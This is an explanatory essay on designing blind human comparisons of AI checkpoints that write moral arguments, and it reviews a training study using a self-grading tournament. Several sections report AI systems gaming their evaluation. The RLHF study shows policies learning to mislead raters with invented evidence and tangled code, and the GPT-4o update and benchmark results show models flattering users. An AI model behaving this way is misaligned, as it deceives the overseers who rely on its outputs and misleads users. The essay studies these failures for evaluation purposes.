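The raters shouldn't know where an argument came from, because that knowledge can change their verdicts. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 423 people compared ethical advice from GPT-4 with advice from a newspaper columnist. They chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when it was unlabeled and 46.8% when a label gave its source. A shift of 7 percentage points could easily hide a real improvement between two checkpoints or create the appearance of one.

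### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

1. Take dilemmas that played no part in training. Have the early and the late checkpoint each write one argument about every dilemma, with the same prompt and settings. Use the first output, because picking the best of several would add another round of selection.
2. Balance the conclusions. As with rubric-free judges, pair arguments that defend the same option and report changes of recommendation separately. Include about as many pairs in favor of telling Sam's doctor as against it.
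3. Hide the checkpoint and the training score. Put the late argument on the left in a random half of the pairs, and give each rater the pairs in a different random order.
4. Ask one main question, such as "Which argument gives better reasons for its conclusion?" Require a choice, and ask for a sentence explaining it.
5. Show each rater a tenth of the pairs again after a few days, with the sides swapped, to measure consistency.
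6. Mix in anchor pairs, which earlier raters have already judged, at the start, middle and end of the rating period.
7. Before the first rating arrives, write down the number of pairs, the rules for excluding raters, the statistical test and the result that would count as "no improvement".

Balancing the conclusions may be the hardest step, because a checkpoint may rarely defend one of the options. The developer can tell the policy which side to take, as MoReBench did with its expert writers, but then the comparison doesn't measure how well the policy chooses a conclusion.

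Writing down the analysis in advance stops a developer from trying several tests and reporting the most flattering one, and it makes later changes visible. A journal accepted Meincke and colleagues' plan for their main study before they collected the data. They then changed the wording of a question, and a programming error removed the planned attention checks. Because the plan was on record, they had to report both departures, and readers can judge how much they matter.

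### How many pairs it takes

If raters have no preference, the late argument should win about half the pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a real preference p is approximately:

pairs = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 190 pairs, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. For a study of moral judgments, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) calculated that they needed at least 197 participants to detect an effect equivalent to a 60% preference between two options.

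These figures assume independent pairs. If ten people each judge the same 78 pairs, the developer has 780 judgments but much less information than 780 independent judgments would give, because a good argument about Dana tends to win with all ten people. The formula that converts a panel of graders into an equivalent number of independent ones applies here too. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments of the same pair, 780 judgments are equivalent to 780 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 410, independent ones. Judgments by one rater are also correlated, so it is better to spread the work over many raters and many dilemmas.

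Blind re-rating by experts is expensive. In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues offered academics and clergy a $250 gift card each, and 17 of them supplied 110 usable responses. At that rate, 780 judgments would take about 120 experts and $30,000. The experts who directly compared advice preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 34% to 75%, so the result is compatible with a strong preference for either source.

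A large sample matters just as much when the result is close to 50%. With 780 independent pairs and an even split, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, so the developer can rule out all but a small preference.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters get tired, skim and change their minds. Suppose a rater has a considered preference about every pair but reports the opposite with probability e. The preference that the developer observes is then:

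observed preference = 0.5 + (real preference − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, a real preference of 60% appears as 56%. Careless rating therefore makes both real improvements and real declines look smaller.

The repeated pairs make it possible to estimate e. A rater gives the same verdict twice by reporting correctly both times or wrongly both times, so:

share of verdicts repeated = (1 − e)² + e²

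If raters repeat 68% of their verdicts, e is 0.2. The table shows the preference a developer would observe and the number of independent pairs needed to detect it.

| Real preference | Raters repeat every verdict | Raters repeat 82% | Raters repeat 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55%, 780 pairs | 54%, 1,220 pairs | 53%, 2,180 pairs |
| 60% | 60%, 190 pairs | 58%, 300 pairs | 56%, 540 pairs |

The correction is approximate because raters are less consistent on close pairs than on clear ones. A rater who remembers a pair will also repeat the earlier verdict and seem more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come days later. A rater can also be consistent without being accurate, for example if the token sentence misleads them both times.

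### Standards that drift

Examination boards have to hold hundreds of examiners to one standard over several weeks of essay marking. English boards commonly slip into each examiner's queue some scripts that senior examiners have already marked. If an examiner's marks stray too far from the agreed ones, the board can stop that examiner and have someone else re-mark the scripts. NAEP, the American test that served as an audit of state exams, has its scorers re-mark a sample of answers from earlier years to check that they still earn the same scores.

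The second method suits moral arguments better, because it needs no correct mark. Suppose raters score arguments one at a time from 1 to 7, with those from the early checkpoint rated in March and those from the late one in May. The late checkpoint scores 0.4 points higher. But a set of old arguments that averaged 4.5 in March averages 4.8 when rated again in May, so 0.3 points of the rise probably come from raters becoming more lenient. This assumes that their leniency increased equally for old and new arguments.

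Comparing pairs removes most of this problem, since a rater who grows more generous does so toward both arguments. A change in taste can still affect the result, as when a rater who has read forty arguments comes to recognize "critics may object" as a stock phrase and starts to mark it down. Anchor pairs that don't contain the phrase won't reveal the change, but the developer can compare each rater's early and late verdicts. If the late checkpoint wins 60% of the first twenty pairs and 45% of the last twenty, raters may have noticed a repeated trick, and their later verdicts may be the better ones.

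Some anchors can have a known answer even in ethics. A developer could copy the answered revision about Dana, replace the copy's objection with one about tax evasion, and pair this damaged copy with the original. A rater who prefers the damaged copy isn't reading closely. MoReBench's stress test included expert arguments at three levels of quality. These could serve the same purpose, though most of the differences between them are easier to see than those between checkpoints.

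### How far people agree about arguments

Three experts scored debate-portal arguments on Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions to produce the Dagstuhl corpus. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. This is modest agreement for specialists in argumentation, and the way they were selected probably raised it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three were chosen from a pool of seven because they agreed with one another in a pilot.

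In a follow-up, *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues asked 102 online workers to rate the same 304 arguments. Ten workers rated each argument. The table shows how well the workers' average ratings agreed with the experts', first for all ten workers and then for two separate groups of five.

| Dimension | All ten | First five | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness of style | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
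| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Global sufficiency (rebuts counterarguments) | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.27 |

Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that the workers did almost as well as experts, that five ratings per argument are too few, and that ten might be enough. The last row is worrying for detecting gaming. The workers agreed with the experts quite well about style but not at all about whether an argument deals with objections, and a token objection can make an argument seem to do that.

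Part of that failure may come from the workers' leniency. Krippendorff's alpha falls when one group gives consistently higher scores than another, and the experts gave about three-quarters of these arguments the lowest score for rebuttal. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had 108 students rate arguments from the corpus, the students also gave high ratings more often than the experts did. Giving more weight to the workers who seemed most reliable raised agreement on rebuttal to 0.19, still the lowest of all the dimensions.

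Comparing pairs should help, because a lenient rater can still choose the better of two arguments. The same paper provides some support for this. For 736 pairs, other online workers had said which argument was more convincing. Their choices had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings of overall quality and 0.56 with the experts' ratings of rebuttal.

Agreement also depends on the kind of text. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), which used simplified guidelines, online workers and experts reached an agreement of at most 0.21 on posts from debate forums and 0.53 on posts from question-and-answer forums. A policy's arguments don't closely resemble either kind of post, so a developer has to measure agreement on those arguments directly. Existing data sets offer little guidance on how many raters to use. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025),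 a survey of these data sets, describes one in which one or two experts rated each item and another in which three experts rated 433 of 1,029 arguments.

Dropping the raters who disagree raises agreement, but in ethics it also throws away information. When more than three students had rated an argument, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, which makes the students look more unanimous than they were. If half of the raters prefer the late checkpoint 70% of the time and the other half prefer it 30% of the time, the average is 50%, but it would be wrong to report that training made no difference. Showing raters some pairs twice helps to distinguish moral disagreement from carelessness, since careless raters give inconsistent answers to the same pair.

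### Blind comparisons of human and AI moral reasoning

Several studies have used blind ratings to compare moral reasoning by people and by language models. Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. Philosophy students had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68, but they used GPT-4's first answer every time. They didn't tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it. On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they did with the students. They also rated its passages as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate.

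Later studies used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to Meincke and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's ethical advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of the public. But some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its advice would sound like his.

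In their pilot, people who saw both pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Paid online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5%, and business students 51.3%. Only the online participants' figure differed significantly from 50%. People who rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7 gave the two sources about the same score.

These results show that readers can find a model's moral reasoning as useful as an expert's, or more so, but not that the reasoning is sounder. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and the writing together. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study of student passages, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its style.

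Blind ratings can also miss a bias in what the answers recommend. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on experiments in which language models consistently favored inaction and said "no" more often than "yes", even when two versions of a question were logically identical. If training made a policy more likely to tell people like Dana to do nothing, raters might never object, and the developer would have to count recommendations to detect the change.

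For a training run, the most useful comparison is between an early and a late checkpoint. If the late checkpoint beats a group of students, the developer learns that it writes well, but the early one might have beaten them by just as much.

### When style gives the checkpoint away

Removing the labels doesn't guarantee that a comparison stays blind. After Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written half of the passages, the participants correctly identified the computer's passage 58% to 82% of the time, depending on the scenario. About 70% mentioned word choice as a difference and about 70% mentioned length, although the researchers had limited GPT-4's answers to 600 characters.

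Two checkpoints of one policy may be harder to tell apart, but training can change style a great deal. A rater who works out that the longer arguments come from later in training may start to favor or distrust them. The developer should ask raters to guess which checkpoint is later, but only after they have given all their verdicts, so that the question doesn't influence their ratings. If they guess well, the comparison wasn't fully blind, but their verdicts weren't necessarily biased, because they may have recognized the later checkpoint by its better arguments.

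An obvious remedy is to have a language model rewrite both arguments in one style. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried something similar with answers from two old GPT-3.5 models. Readers initially identified the source of an answer 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 imitate human examples by rewriting the first model's answers to be shorter and contain typos. Readers identified the source less often after this, but still did better than chance.

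The rewriting also affected agreement. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, readers had tended to agree with the models more than with people. They showed no such preference for the rewritten answers. Garcia and colleagues think this probably means that good writing makes a moral judgment more acceptable. But length and typos didn't predict agreement by themselves, so the preference may instead have disappeared because the shorter versions had lost some of their reasons. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because readers' preference for the first model's original answers was weak and not statistically significant.

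Rewriting could damage the arguments about Dana in the same way. A model that rewrites the token revision in plain prose may drop the empty sentence as redundant, or add a reason to improve it. Either change removes the fault that raters were supposed to find. If the model condenses the answered revision, it may cut the advice to give Sam until tonight, which was the main improvement.

Collecting ratings of both the originals and the rewrites is safer. Before raters see the rewrites, a separate reader should list the claims and reasons in each version and reject any rewrite that adds or loses one. A preference that appears in both sets of ratings is unlikely to depend on style alone. If it appears only in ratings of the originals, either style caused it or the rewriting removed something that mattered, and comparing the lists may show which.

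### When raters are persuaded

Even careful, well-paid raters can approve of bad answers if training has made those answers persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with a hidden answer key. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy against a reward model that has learned from people's ratings.

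The first task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and separately against one built from people's judgments of arguments on this task. The second task was programming, where the reward was for passing a program's two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

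For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training. They didn't know which version had written an output, no one saw the same question twice, and correct verdicts earned more money. They had 3 minutes for each answer about a passage and 10 minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
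|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, gives a change in correctness of −1.8 for the first of these runs, where approval rose by 9.4 points. A developer with only the blind ratings would have concluded that all three runs worked.

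In each setup, at least 71% of raters made more mistakes than before, even though raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tested them slightly more. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the policy gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

This seems to have happened because the raters and the reward shared the same weaknesses. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the program it replaced, but its tangled code made the fault harder to find. For moral arguments, people are therefore a weaker check on a training grader that learned from human preferences.

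The arguments about passages are closer to ethics, and the changes in them are harder to classify. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters caught easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and they contained subtler fallacies and more convincing invented evidence. In ethics, where nobody can call the conclusion wrong, greater consistency would be a real improvement. Invented evidence would still be a fault, but raters would have to look it up to notice.

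*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar gap between approval and substance. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that earned the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But on the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common. Empty rhetoric and weasel words closely resemble the token objection and the vague hedge.

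Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and Wen and colleagues didn't test raters with more time. A developer can give raters as long as they need and let them check facts. Before choosing between two arguments, raters could also copy out the reason each one gives for rejecting an objection. The answered revision about Dana gives a reason, that she protects nobody by keeping the seizure to herself, but the token revision gives none. Copying out the reasons might make raters less likely to be misled by smooth writing, but it would help less against a bad reason that is fluently written.

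### The GPT-4o update that testers thought was slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

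OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It believes that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured flattery.

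More user ratings would probably not have helped, because the users in the trial liked the answers. The hands-on testers were experienced designers who spent a lot of time with each new model, so they could notice a change in its general manner that wasn't visible in any single answer. But their main concern was tone and style, and they never explicitly flagged flattery.

The case supports taking such impressions seriously, but it is only one case, and OpenAI wrote the account after it knew the outcome. The account omits how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often did, halting releases because of their unease alone would block many good updates.

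A developer training a policy on moral arguments could have a few experienced readers read fifty arguments from each checkpoint in one sitting, without knowing which checkpoint is which, and describe anything that bothers them. Someone else can then turn each complaint into a specific question, such as "Does the argument agree with whatever the person asking already wanted to do?", and have other blind readers answer it for arguments about new dilemmas.

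## A model trained to argue about moral dilemmas

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues that trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas. They started from a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with 4.5 billion effective parameters. The model wrote arguments and graded them by comparing them with one another, and these grades supplied the training reward. The researchers hoped that a model rewarded for arguing better would also judge better.

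### Dilemmas from four novels

If a dilemma has an easy way out, a policy can score well by proposing a trivial compromise. The researchers therefore wanted cases in which nobody could fulfill both duties. A larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, read *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and extracted 185 candidates, nearly half of them from *Les Misérables*. For each one it also wrote the situation and the two competing duties as statements in formal logic. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

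1. The situation is compatible with the first duty.
2. The situation is compatible with the second duty.
3. The situation is not compatible with both duties at once.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. But the solver checks only the logical statements, so the result depends on how the larger model wrote them. If it described Dana's two duties as "Dana tells the doctor" and "Dana tells nobody", the case would pass. If it described the first duty as "the doctor finds out", the case would fail, because Sam could ring the doctor himself. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee that a real dilemma has no compromise.

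The example in the larger model's instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, also contains a mistake. Its description of the situation already states that he has stolen the bread, which contradicts the duty not to steal, so the example fails the second condition. The mistake couldn't have let a false dilemma into training, since the solver rejects such cases, but it may have caused the larger model to spoil some good dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also acknowledge that the statements treat every duty as absolute. The statements can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, and Dana has to decide whether it does.

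The policy received each dilemma in five prompts, each with an instruction to argue strictly from a different ethical framework: Kantian deontology (duties that bind everyone), utilitarianism (the best consequences), virtue ethics (good character), care ethics (responsibilities within relationships) or social contract theory (rules that people could agree to). All 780 prompts required a verdict in the form of a clear, justified recommendation.

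### Eight arguments in a tournament

The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared all 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. It reasoned through Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions and gave verdicts on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality, but only the overall verdict affected the reward. If the model preferred a different argument when the order changed, which the researchers call a *presentation flip*, they counted the pair as a tie.

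A statistical model that allows for ties, the Rao-Kupper model, turned the results into a strength s for each answer:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^(s₁) ÷ (e^(s₁) + ν × e^(s₂))

The constant ν is greater than 1, which leaves some probability for a tie. With ν = 2, for example, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. If e^s is 2 for one answer and 1 for the other, the stronger one wins 50% of the time, loses 20% and ties 30%.

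Graders often favor long answers, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the strength:

reward = s − 0.3 × (answer's length − group's average length) ÷ standard deviation of the group's lengths

advantage = reward − average reward of the other seven answers

Unlike standard GRPO, this formula doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all score about the same.

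The policy wrote out its reasoning before each answer, but the researchers applied the training updates only to the visible answer, a technique called *masking*. Training went through the prompts twice, in 48 steps. The grader was the same model as the policy, so it also changed at every step.

### How closely the grader matched people

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues validated the grader on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments from a public collection, described in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). For each argument, ten people said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. The argument's score was the share who said yes, with more weight for the more reliable raters.

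When the small grader gave the same verdict in both orders, that verdict matched people's ratings 78.5% of the time. But it left 33.5% of pairs unresolved, so it chose the argument people had rated higher in only about 52% of all pairs and the other argument in about 14%. The 31-billion-parameter model was barely more accurate on the pairs it resolved, at 80.4%, but it left only 10.7% unresolved.

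The small grader's accuracy depended heavily on the gap between the two arguments' human scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was right on 93.3% of resolved pairs when the scores differed by more than 0.75, but on only 55.0% when they differed by at most 0.25. Such close pairs are hard for people too. When Gretz and colleagues had people compare a sample of them directly, the majority agreed with the original scores 66% of the time, excluding the pairs on which people were most divided. Accuracy on close pairs is probably a better guide to how the grader performs in training than the overall 78.5%, because eight answers from one policy to one prompt are likely to be similar in quality.

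The texts were also much shorter than the policy's answers. Gretz and colleagues limited arguments to 210 characters, about 35 words, while the policy's answers averaged 1,078 words by the end of training. Another check used debate-portal arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts had rated. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma grader agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but it never supplied a reward.

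After training, the grader left 47.3% of the same 15,000 pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%. Presentation flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, and explicit ties from 3.6% to 8.8%. On the 6,433 pairs that it resolved both before and after training, its accuracy hardly changed (82.4% before, 82.2% after), but these were less than half of the pairs and probably the easier ones. If the grader became equally indecisive about the policy's own arguments, the reward carried less information late in training.

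The validation also wrongly suggested that training would reward persuasive writing most, because the small grader's overall verdict on human-written arguments matched its rhetoric verdict most often. During training, the overall reward followed the grader's verdicts on dialectic most closely (a rank correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). These verdicts are the grader's own labels, so the correlations don't show that the winning arguments really dealt better with objections.

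### The style that won

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers compared its answers to the same prompts on the first and second pass through the data. They measured 101 features of layout, grammar and wording, 58 of which changed in the same direction in the main run and both variants. The table shows how often certain words appeared on the second pass compared with the first.

| Assigned framework | "must", "should" | "because" | "though", "although" | "even if", "no matter" | "can", "may", "might" |
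|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | +24% | −29% | −11% | −42% | −13% |
| Utilitarianism | +34% | −22% | −39% | −30% | +26% |
| Virtue ethics | +36% | −24% | −14% | −30% | +22% |
| Care ethics | +49% | −26% | −24% | −50% | +27% |
| Social contract theory | +39% | −2% | −36% | −33% | +12% |

Sentences also became shorter and simpler, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings. Early answers tended to make a claim and justify it with "because", while later ones more often derived an obligation with "thus" and "must". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic, because words such as "may" became more common under four of the five frameworks. The policy didn't adopt one moral theory, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer in answers to Kantian prompts.

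In an invented example of such a change, an early answer about Dana might read, "Although Sam will feel betrayed, Dana should tell the doctor, because a seizure at the wheel could kill someone." A later one might read, "Dana must tell the doctor. A promise cannot cover a danger to other people. Thus she must act today." The later answer sounds more certain, but it gives essentially the same reason and no longer mentions the betrayal. Word counts can't show whether the real answers lost considerations like the betrayal or only the words that introduced them, such as "although."

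The measured change is probably smaller than the full effect of training, because most first-pass answers came from a policy that was already partly trained, and the comparison leaves out what it had learned by then. However, much of the rise in "must" and "should" came with longer answers. The rise was 1.01 standard deviations in total and 0.26 after correcting for length.

To find out whether the reward had caused the change, the researchers compared the rewards of the eight answers in each group. For each feature, they calculated how much an answer's advantage rose when the feature was one standard deviation more common than in the rest of the group. "Must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward, at +0.12. Half of the 58 features had a statistically significant association, and 82% of those changed in the rewarded direction.

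This is good evidence that the tournament selected for the style, but it doesn't prove that the grader was responding to the words themselves, because an answer with more "musts" may also contain a better argument. A developer could test this by softening the wording of winning answers while keeping their reasons, then running the comparisons again. Bullet points also became more common, but the tournament didn't reward them, since answers with more of them did slightly worse.

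Separate evidence suggests that model graders judge hedged answers less favorably. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had a Llama model compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons at first, but only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to its answers without otherwise changing the content.

### Why the answers grew

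During training, the policy's average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty worked as intended, nearly eliminating the grader's bias toward longer answers within a group. That bias would have been 0.30 standard deviations of advantage for each standard deviation of length without the penalty, and was −0.04 with it.

But the penalty depends only on an answer's length relative to the seven others in its group. Suppose eight answers average 800 words with a standard deviation of 100. A 900-word answer loses 0.3. If every answer then grows by 300 words, a 1,200-word answer loses the same 0.3, so the penalty doesn't deter growth shared by the whole group.

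This explains why the penalty didn't stop the growth, but not what caused it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the rewarded style tends to come in longer answers, and that masking meant the policy could respond to the reward only in the visible answer. Its written reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words over the same period. In a variant without masking, the reasoning grew by 47% and the answers by only 17%. The researchers conclude that the growth was a by-product of learning the style and not a way of gaming the grader, which is plausible because longer answers had no advantage within a group. A run that penalized every word above a fixed length would test this directly.

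### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks not used in training. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to discourage sycophancy and sensitivity to presentation. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, chosen examples |
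|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

The figures for reversals come from MoralChoice, a survey of models' moral views introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It includes 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, in which neither of two possible actions is clearly preferable. After training, the policy changed its verdict less than half as often as before when the options appeared in the opposite order. It also recognized slightly more of the scenarios as ambiguous (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so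 it hadn't become steadier by ignoring the conflict.

A policy that always refused to help the mother, or always agreed to, would get a perfect score on this test, so the test measures consistency and not whether a verdict is right. Consistency also isn't always desirable in ethics. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that a model may be inconsistent for recognizable moral or contextual reasons if it makes those reasons clear. The order of two options is hardly such a reason, so fewer reversals are still a small improvement.

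Even random worked examples reduced reversals by more than training did. This makes the improvement from training less impressive, and suggests that the model can become more consistent without learning to reason better about morality. But the examples also led the model to call more clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve: 103 of 587 with random examples and 32 with chosen ones, compared with 5 before training and 3 after it.

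The next three rows of the table come from the benchmark in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far models flatter their users. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict comes in two versions: the original post, whose author other users had cleared of blame, and GPT-4o's retelling from the other person's side. A model shows *moral sycophancy* if it clears both narrators. In Dana's case, it would tell Dana that she was right to ring the doctor and tell Sam that he had done nothing wrong by driving. The policy did this in 45.3% of conflicts before training and 44.0% after, close to the 48% average for the 11 models tested in *ELEPHANT*.

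The retellings make the exact rate of sycophancy uncertain. Wang's early 2026 audit, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If GPT-4o left out what made the other person blameworthy, it may be reasonable to clear both narrators. The comparison before and after training is more reliable than either figure alone because it uses the same posts.

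A reply *accepts the user's framing* if it adopts a doubtful premise without questioning it. For example, Sam might write that his sister wants to report him over "two dizzy spells", and the policy might advise him without asking whether they were seizures. The rate of such replies rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, but each version of the model had scored its own replies, so the scorer changed along with the policy. The researchers therefore had the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model score both sets. By its scores, the rate also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, and its labels for individual replies matched the small model's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-4o, against human labels, but nobody has done this for the two Gemma scorers. Because both showed an increase, a small rise is likely, but nobody knows how common the problem is.

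De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the firmer verdicts and the greater acceptance of users' premises have the same cause. A policy rewarded for reaching a verdict must base it on some premise, and the easiest one to use is already in the prompt. If this is right, the two tendencies should increase together during training, but the researchers haven't tested this prediction.

### Can a fable supply an answer key?

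The accuracy figures come from *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition. A model has to choose each story's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf replies that the crane should be grateful to have got its head out of his mouth. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

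After training, the policy's accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8), or about 22 fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the fable benchmark as the only one of their three with "unambiguous normative correctness". That is too strong, because the answer key mostly records the moral that an author or translator attached to the story. A reader has to understand what the story is meant to teach to choose the right option, but can still think it bad advice.

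The key also depends in places on the moral opinions of the people who compiled it. When Marcuzzo and colleagues had people check the fables, 152 needed at least one new option, and the team replaced morals that reflected values it judged outdated. The checkers agreed well in a trial but still found some fables ambiguous.

Many fables also support more than one good moral. When three models wrote morals in their own words, people rated how well the morals fitted the story at 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 on average. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.35) with how closely a moral resembled the original, so a developer couldn't use the original morals to grade free-form answers. Multiple choice avoids most of this problem, because the alternatives come from other fables or from only part of the story. But it doesn't test whether a model would reject a bad moral. When Marcuzzo and colleagues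 replaced the right answer with "None of the other options", GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 30.1%.

The answer key is therefore useful for measuring how well a model interprets stories, and the policy seems to have become slightly worse at this. The key can't be used to tell whether the policy's arguments improved, because choosing a moral doesn't require an argument. The cause of the decline is unclear. Gemma had probably seen many of these fables before, so training may have weakened its memory of them. One of the wrong options for each fable is based only on the opening of the story. If the policy chose that option in most of its new mistakes, the decline would fit its greater tendency to accept the first framing it is given.

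### Two variants of the run

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training twice, changing one design choice each time. One variant applied the updates to the policy's written reasoning as well as its answers. The other replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a model had invented. Verdicts were about as steady in both variants as in the main run.

The variant with invented dilemmas reproduced 69% of the significant style changes, at almost full strength. The style therefore can't come mainly from nineteenth-century novels, so the reward is the most likely source. Without masking, the policy showed a similar share of the changes, but more weakly, and regained about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on fables. However, it accepted users' framing more often than the main policy, by 5.8 percentage points in its own scoring and 6.6 in the larger model's.

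Both variants were more sycophantic than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Because each configuration ran only once, the researchers attribute a difference to a design choice only when one variant shows it and the other doesn't. Both variants showed this increase, so it can't be credited to masking or the novels, and the main run may have scored low by chance.

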